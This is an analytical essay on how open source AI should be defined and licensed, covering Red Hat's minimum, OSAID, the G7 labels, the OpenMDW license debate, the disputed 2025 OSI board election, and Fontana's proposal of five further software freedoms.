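Most of this is consistent if meeting Red Hat's minimum is necessary but not sufficient. Fontana told TechTarget not to call something open source AI "unless" its weights and software meet Red Hat's test, which doesn't imply that every model that meets it qualifies. It is also consistent to believe that developers ought to disclose their data and to doubt that a definition can make them do it. But Red Hat presented its minimum as what makes open source AI "achievable", which suggests that meeting it is enough, and it isn't enough by the standard Fontana applied in Ghent.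 He has also moved from calling the analogue of source code unclear to treating training data as the leading candidate, though he has never said outright that a model must come with its data. His position is best read as a rule about labels that companies can follow today, plus an ideal that he doubts most of them can meet.

### Llama's license and Apache 2.0

Even the minimum excludes many well-known models. Meta's license for Llama limits commercial use above a certain number of users, forbids using the model to train competing ones, and restricts its use in some places and for some purposes. The Chinese company DeepSeek also restricted the use of its early models before it moved to the MIT license. In 2024 Fontana complained that many licenses discriminated against groups or fields of activity while their publishers still claimed to be open. The OSD excludes such licenses for the same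 reason.

His other objection is practical. He told TechTarget that these licenses are usually "bespoke, unfamiliar" and contain elaborate limits on use that are "difficult to interpret", even if some publishers mean well. A company's lawyers have to read each one and guess how a court would apply terms that no court has ruled on. Lawyers already understand Apache 2.0 for both software and models, so it avoids that work, though he doesn't think it is the only good choice.

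RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that the Chinese developer Moonshot used the MIT name for its K2 model's license, although the license was not open source, and that its license for K3 is more restrictive. Alibaba released one size of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and a much larger one under a source-available license with commercial restrictions.

### Four models and three rules

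Suppose a company is choosing among three models, all of which come with open source software for running them. The first has weights under Apache 2.0, but its developer has disclosed nothing about its training data. The second is released under Llama's license. The third comes with its weights, training code and data, all under open licenses. The table also includes a fourth model, whose developer publishes the weights and training code under Apache 2.0 and describes the data fully but can't legally share it.

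| Model | Red Hat's minimum | OSAID 1.0 | A rule requiring the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apache 2.0, undisclosed data | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Llama's license | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Open weights, code and data | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Apache 2.0, open training code, data described but not shared | Passes | Passes | Fails |

OSAID and the stricter rule give different results only for the fourth model. Red Hat's minimum differs from both on the Apache-licensed model with undisclosed data, a kind of model far more common than the fourth.

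The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed labels for these differences in a non-binding statement dated May 29. "Weights Available AI" covers models with use restrictions, such as Llama. "Open Weights AI" requires an open source license for the weights and the code for running the model, which is close to Red Hat's minimum. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and either the data or, where sharing it is impossible, detailed information about it, much as OSAID does. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data in all cases.

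In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk applied these labels to 68 widely used models, a sample it had drawn up in mid-May and then slightly enlarged. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available and 20 as Open Weights. None reached either of the "Open Source" tiers. So about half of the models that people could download met something like Red Hat's minimum, and none met OSAID's standard. IBM's models were borderline because IBM documents their training in detail but doesn't publish the training code. Red Hat, which IBM owns, had thus set a minimum that IBM's models could meet.

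RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, research models that do come with data, code and weights, because it didn't consider them competitive. The count therefore shows only that full openness is rare among leading models. By September the firm was tracking 96 models, of which 51% were open in some way. It thought the best outcome might be for "open weights" to become the usual term for models and "open source" to describe only source code.

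### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation thinks models need a license of their own. Its permissive license, OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), covers everything a developer chooses to release with a model. The foundation published version 1.1 on May 28, 2026, and submitted it to the OSI on August 13.

Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, made the foundation's case for the OpenMDW license. A model release mixes weights, software, documentation and sometimes data, and different legal rights may apply to each. Academic researchers had told the foundation that they struggled to work out which license belonged on which part. OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, requires them only to keep the license and notices, and places no conditions on what the model produces. Nvidia had already adopted it for 19 models.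 *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), on the license's own website, lists 48 groups of models from 12 publishers.

Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no "compelling reason" to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0, and that he knew of no Red Hat work that intended to use it. His colleague Caldeira (2025), Red Hat's chief technology officer for the Asia-Pacific region, had been more enthusiastic, writing in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* that the license simplified the legal side of model releases. The foundation's argument is strongest when a developer also releases data, since database rights may then apply and Apache 2.0 doesn't mention them. OpenMDW seems to offer little that Apache 2.0 lacks when a developer releases only weights and software.

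He objected mainly to a clause under which anyone who sues, claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses every right under the license, unless the suit responds to a similar one from the other side. Version 1.0 had applied this only to patent suits. Fontana (2026) replied to the submission within an hour in *For Approval*, asking what would happen to an open source developer who believed that a model's output infringed the copyright in code used to train it. If she sued the provider, she could lose her license to the model and to any Python code released with it. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit would not affect her license, and a patent suit would end only her patent license.

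This is consistent with Red Hat's view that AI tools seldom copy enough code to matter, because a developer with a real claim should be able to bring it, however rare such claims are.

Fontana also thought it unclear what the Model Materials included. Dolan had described a model release as a unit whose parts work together, but the license doesn't require them to. A copyright claim over one model might therefore end a person's rights to the documentation of two others, published elsewhere by the same company. Fontana suggested that licensors identify everything in a release, which would make the clause somewhat less of a problem. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026), a lawyer on the list, feared that a licensee could lose its entire business and said she would not tell a user that this was an acceptable open source license.

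Dolan answered that the OSI had approved a comparable clause before, in a license from the library organization OCLC that any intellectual property claim would terminate. Fontana had said he could think of no approved license like OpenMDW, so the example weakens his claim that the clause was new. Fontana also admitted the next day that he had misread the Mozilla license, where a patent suit ends copyright permissions too. Dolan also argued that the OSD contains nothing about termination, and that objections to the clause were really proposals to change the rules.

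In reply, Fontana pointed to the OSI's software freedom criterion. He recalled that the criterion dated from a time when "relatively sophisticated submitters" were arguing that the OSI had to approve any license that didn't literally violate the OSD. In messages quoted below a later post by Dolan, Luis Villa, another lawyer, objected that the OSI had never defined software freedom, and that this invited endless argument. Joshua Gay of the engineering association IEEE suggested that the board could give the term meaning by explaining its decisions, as common-law courts do.

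Fontana urged the OSI not to create a looser standard for "AI licenses", since OpenMDW covers ordinary code and someone could use it for a project without AI. Dolan agreed, saying the foundation was not asking for one. The license was also ambiguous about how it allocates risk. Dolan offered to state the foundation's interpretation in its FAQ, noting that a new version of the license would not change the terms of models already released. On September 3, when the discussion had passed 90 messages, RedMonk reported that it was still unclear whether the OSI would approve the license.

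## The 2025 board election and the case for looking beyond licenses

Fontana was an ordinary participant on the OSI's mailing list when he argued against OpenMDW, because his attempt to return to the OSI's board had failed the year before. In early 2025, six years after his last term ended, he ran for a seat chosen by the OSI's individual members. He wrote in his candidate statement that he most wanted to preserve and expand the OSI's "authority and credibility" in maintaining the definition of open source and reviewing licenses.

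He ran on a joint platform with Bradley Kuhn, who sought a seat chosen by the OSI's affiliates, about 76 nonprofits and software projects. Kuhn summarized its four planks on his candidate page, Open Source Initiative's *Bradley Kuhn*:

1. Repeal OSAID.
2. Adopt a formal process for reviewing licenses that the OSI has already approved.
3. Remove the "code of silence" from the agreement that directors sign.
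4. Welcome directors who use free and open source software for their OSI work.

Kuhn called the first, third and fourth planks urgent because they concerned recent policies that had put the OSI out of step with similar charities. The fourth was partly about his own situation, since the OSI collected signatures through DocuSign, a proprietary service, and Kuhn refuses on ethical grounds to use proprietary software for volunteer work.

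Repealing OSAID mattered most to both men. Kuhn warned that the OSI wanted the European Union and other governments to adopt the definition officially. Carlo Piana, a director seeking re-election, had helped write OSAID. He replied in *A Vision for OSI's Future* that without it, opportunists would have diluted the term "open source", and that the EU's AI Act had made a definition urgent. McCoy Smith, who was running against Fontana, wanted to defend OSAID and fix it if necessary. Another participant in the OSI's forum asked what repeal would achieve beyond making it easier for Meta to advertise "open source AI". OSAID gives the OSI a text to cite against such advertising, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

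### The rule on public dissent

The board agreement required directors to raise any disagreements during deliberations and afterwards to "support publicly all Board decisions", especially those that were not unanimous. The platform, as quoted in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, said this "goes too far" and asked for "less sweeping and more conventional language".

Fontana gave an example in the forum thread *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*. Suppose the OSI began reviewing old licenses, as the second plank proposed, and a director thought the board had approved one of them by mistake. The director could not say so in public, because the approval was a board decision. A defender of the clause answered that nobody would try to catch directors out on technicalities. Fontana replied that if the board would not enforce the clause in such a case, it should rewrite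 the clause to match what it would enforce.

Piana called the rule "good governance" and said that directors who contradict the board in public weaken an organization they have a legal duty to protect, and that anyone who could not accept this should step aside. Smith compared it to "disagree and commit", a principle he knew from 20 years at Intel, under which people argue freely until a decision is made and then carry it out. A former director who had joined the board in 2016 said that board had been too dysfunctional to direct its staff, and that the agreement had been a major factor in the recovery. The former director still thought directors could dissent in public, but only rarely and carefully.

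Fontana rejected the comparison with Intel because a company's rule for employees is a poor model for a nonprofit's board. In an LWN comment after the vote, *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only, but the true advice given* (2025), he argued that a director can support a decision without agreeing with it. The director can accept that the board decided properly and finally, and still say respectfully that it was wrong. He acknowledged that the current directors seemed to read the clause more strictly.

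The two sides were closer than the slogans suggest, since Fontana also thought directors should publicly oppose a major new decision only in the most unusual circumstances. They differed mainly over old decisions, including OSAID. A director bound by the clause could hardly campaign in public for OSAID's repeal.

### The vote and the 47-hour deadline

Candidates attended orientation calls on February 19 and 25. Kuhn (2025) writes in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that Fontana asked when candidates would have to sign the board agreement, and that the OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, said only the winners would.

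On March 3, after nominations had closed, the OSI corrected the number of seats. It had advertised two individual seats and one affiliate seat all year, but the true numbers were the reverse, which left Fontana competing for a single seat. In *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), Kuhn wrote that Debian would have nominated a third reform candidate had it known there were two affiliate seats. He asked the OSI to reopen nominations, though he put the error down to honest mistakes and did not think the election was "rigged". (FOSS Force later reported that the OSI noticed the error only after voting ended, but Kuhn's post describes the correction two weeks earlier.)

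Voting closed at 10:00 Pacific time on March 17. At 11:01 the OSI emailed Kuhn that candidates had to sign the board agreement by 10:00 on March 19, about 47 hours later, to have their names considered in the count. Kuhn reproduced the email in *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (2025). The OSI sent the demand to all 11 candidates who were not already directors, according to FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025). Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, explained that the organization had heard during the voting that some candidates might not intend to sign.

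Fontana and Kuhn each returned a signed document before the deadline. Bentley Hensel, another candidate, signed after it. The OSI excluded all three and published these totals in *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025):

| Electorate | Seats | Candidates counted | Valid ballots | Empty ballots | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates | 2 | 4 | 47 | 1 | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle |
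| Individuals | 1 | 5 | 148 | 11 | McCoy Smith |

The OSI said two of the excluded candidates had not signed the current agreement. Hinds said Fontana and Kuhn had "refused", and that in the five years since the agreement took its current form, no earlier candidate had announced that they wouldn't sign it. Kuhn insisted both had signed, and accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots. Maffulli replied that the agreement they signed "was not the one the board sent you".

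Open Source Watch reported that both men had struck out the disputed clause. In a later post in *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*, Fontana described his version as the agreement with an addendum. Under the addendum, directors would "endeavor to publicly support Board decisions", but could dissent on matters central to the OSI's mission if they spoke for themselves, backed the board as an institution and respected their legal duties. It also exempted decisions made before a director joined, which would have left Fontana free to oppose OSAID. In the same post he apologized for the phrase "code of silence", which he had suggested.

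Both men signed altered versions of the text the OSI had sent. The OSI could reasonably argue that signing altered terms does not mean accepting the original ones. Its timing is harder to defend, because after the ballots were in it changed what candidates had heard at orientation. It also didn't need to exclude anyone from the count. The vote was advisory, so the board could have counted every ballot and then declined to appoint a winner who would not sign.

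Nobody outside the OSI can tell from the published result how Fontana did. Voters ranked the candidates. In a count for one seat, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots pass to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority (75 of 148, if no ballots run out of names). Because the OSI removed Fontana before the first round, a ballot that ranked him first and Smith second counted for Smith from the start. Smith's win is therefore compatible with Fontana finishing first or last. Some of the 11 empty ballots may have named only excluded candidates, but the totals don't show whether they did. A forum moderator argued in *Poll* that this method requires counting only eligible candidates. That is a reason to leave the three out when choosing directors, but the OSI could still have published a second count that included them.

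### From the petition to the end of the spring elections

Ian Kelling, a board member of the Free Software Foundation, and Aaron Wolf, another free software advocate, organized a petition for the full results. A reader, josh (2025), pointed out in *Everything hinges on the real vote tally* that the results could embarrass either side. If the excluded candidates had won only a tiny share of the vote, that would mean the members did not want their reforms and the irregularities had probably changed nothing. In July 2025 Kuhn wrote that the OSI was still withholding the figures.

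The OSI published the findings of an internal review on April 21. It promised better ways for supporters to give feedback, an explanation of the voting system, and a check on candidates' eligibility before future votes, including an agreement for candidates to sign when nominated. Asking for signatures at nomination would prevent a repeat of the March dispute, and amounts to an admission that the OSI had asked too late. A critic in *Outcomes from the Election Retro* complained that the review did not explain why the OSI had realized it needed the eligibility check only after voting began.

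In January 2026 the board decided not to hold an election that spring. According to the minutes, Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026), interim executive director Deb Bryant gave three reasons: only one of the three employees who had run past elections remained, a new permanent director would soon arrive, and public elections had not achieved their purpose. Josh Berkus cast the only vote against the decision. In the public announcement, *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), Bryant called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group".

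Some readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) saw the pause as an excuse to avoid accountability. Kelling was more sympathetic, although he had led the petition. He thought a volunteer board needed time to deliberate, and that the OSI's elections were unusual for an American charity. Another reader gave the counterexample of Software in the Public Interest, whose bylaws provide for elections. Kuhn had written during the campaign that he would support ending the advisory votes because they gave members only an illusion of power.

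The board set up a working group to recommend a new way of choosing directors by September 2026. Its six initial members, listed in Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026), were all sitting directors, including Piana and Suehle, who chaired it. The group's mandate included studying nonprofits whose boards choose their own successors but consult outsiders more continuously than a yearly vote allows. The board discussed admitting outside members in March, and the group ran a public survey. On December 2 the OSI published an update on this work, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), and introduced it with a commitment to governance that fits both "the needs of the ecosystem" and its bylaws, under which the board fills its own seats.

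### The exploitation paradox

On February 2, 2026, Fontana gave a talk in Ghent called "The exploitation paradox in open source". He spoke in a personal capacity, while on vacation, and AI was only his last example. According to Brockmeier, Fontana argued that open source is a conservative field because its gatekeepers, who had once included him, don't want to revise its definitions, even though the conditions around those definitions keep changing. He called these conditions "infrastructure", meaning the technical, social and commercial setting of software.

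He saw a recurring pattern in which a change in infrastructure gives someone a one-sided advantage, people write a license to correct it, and the license creates a new advantage for someone else. It began in the late 1970s, when it became clear that copyright covered software and owners could stop others from sharing it. The GPL used copyright to keep software free, but it also made dual licensing possible. If a company owns all the copyright in a GPL-covered database, customers who want to build it into a closed product have to buy a proprietary license, which only the company can sell. To keep that position as outsiders contribute code, the company asks them to sign over their copyright or grant it special rights. The GPL doesn't forbid this arrangement, which gives the company a power that nobody else has.

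Then companies began to offer software as a service. Because they never distributed copies, they could modify GPL code without publishing the changes. The AGPL was meant to close this gap. Fontana thought it was well intended but perhaps not well designed. Businesses now often use it for dual licensing, because customers who dislike its terms have a reason to pay for a commercial license.

His next example was HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud systems. Startups built around popular open source projects had found that large cloud providers could often run services based on those projects better than the startups could. HashiCorp responded by moving from the Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License, a source-available license that restricts production use and converts to an open source license after some years. Fontana said companies really aim such licenses at competitors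 but don't honestly say so. The licenses also benefit from public confusion about the term "open source", which the OSI had tried and failed to register as a trademark.

HashiCorp fits the pattern less neatly than the GPL and AGPL do. Those licenses were remedies for the community that others later abused, whereas HashiCorp changed its license to protect itself. It could also reply that the cloud providers held the one-sided power. An LWN reader, "paulj", made the related point that users of important free software are often well-paid employees of profitable companies, while the volunteer maintainer gets nothing and has to deal with their demands.

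Fontana also discussed "ethical" licenses, which forbid harmful uses such as human rights violations. A forerunner, the JSON license of 2002, added to the MIT license a condition that the software be used "for Good, not Evil". These licenses break the OSD's rule against discriminating between uses, and on a slide he called them "principled, but misdirected". He had some sympathy for their authors, who can't pass laws and so use the only legal tool they know. He saw the same limits in proposals for licenses that would forbid using code to create AI models.

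### Five more freedoms

Fontana thought licenses were too "brittle" for these problems, so he proposed five further freedoms to supplement the existing ones. For example, a hospital might book appointments through a hosted service based on an open source database. The traditional freedoms allow it to run, study, modify and share the database code. Fontana's additions concern its dependence on the whole system.

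- **Reproduce:** The hospital could rebuild the working system, which takes more than compiling the source. Fontana was extending the idea of reproducible builds, which let independent people compile the same code and check that they get identical programs.
- **Verify:** It could check the provider's claim that the service runs the published code and not a modified version.
- **Participate:** It would have some way to take part in the project's development and, ideally, its governance. The right to modify only lets it change its own copy.
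- **Exit:** It could realistically leave. Anyone may legally fork an open source project, but Fontana said that this now usually costs too much, so he wanted an explicit "right to compete". Source-available licenses directly conflict with that right.
- **Stewardship:** People would treat the work of sustaining a project and its community as part of what open source means.

Participation drew the most criticism. An LWN reader called "sionescu" objected "vehemently" that users who believe a project owes them something are already burning maintainers out, and that users and maintainers may want incompatible things. Another, "daenzer", added that a project has to be able to turn away careless or malicious contributors. Brockmeier, who edits LWN, replied that he had understood the idea as a community norm, aimed mainly at projects that one company controls. He cited the Apache Software Foundation,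 whose board might step in if a project shut out everyone except a few companies' employees. Daenzer answered that it was then misleading to derive participation from the right to modify, which a license actually grants.

That criticism is sound. To grant the right to modify, an author only has to refrain from suing, but participation requires somebody to read and answer proposals, which a volunteer who publishes code for free hasn't agreed to do. Fontana worded his claim cautiously, saying that a user should "ideally" have "some way" of taking part, and he did not want a free-for-all. The claim is reasonable for a company that invites outside contributions and depends on them, but much weaker for one person's hobby project. Stewardship has a similar problem, since it is more a job someone must do than a freedom.

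A reader signing as "SLi" raised a different concern, that if the new freedoms adapt to circumstances, companies can exploit their vagueness, as they already do with the word "open". But the freedoms will become outdated, as the old definitions did, if somebody fixes their meaning. SLi suggested letting an open, participatory process maintain the definition, but noted that its participants might one day vote to include source-available licenses.

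Fontana offered no means of enforcement either. A copyright holder can sue a company that violates the GPL, and even a small risk of a lawsuit persuades some companies to comply, but nobody can sue over a lack of solidarity, the quality he associated with participation. Some of the five could work without new law. The hospital could demand a contract that provides for audits and a way to move its data, and a foundation can make open governance a condition of hosting a project. These options require bargaining power or an institution willing to act. The OSI's members and affiliates had neither in 2025, when they could vote for directors but could not make the board count their votes.
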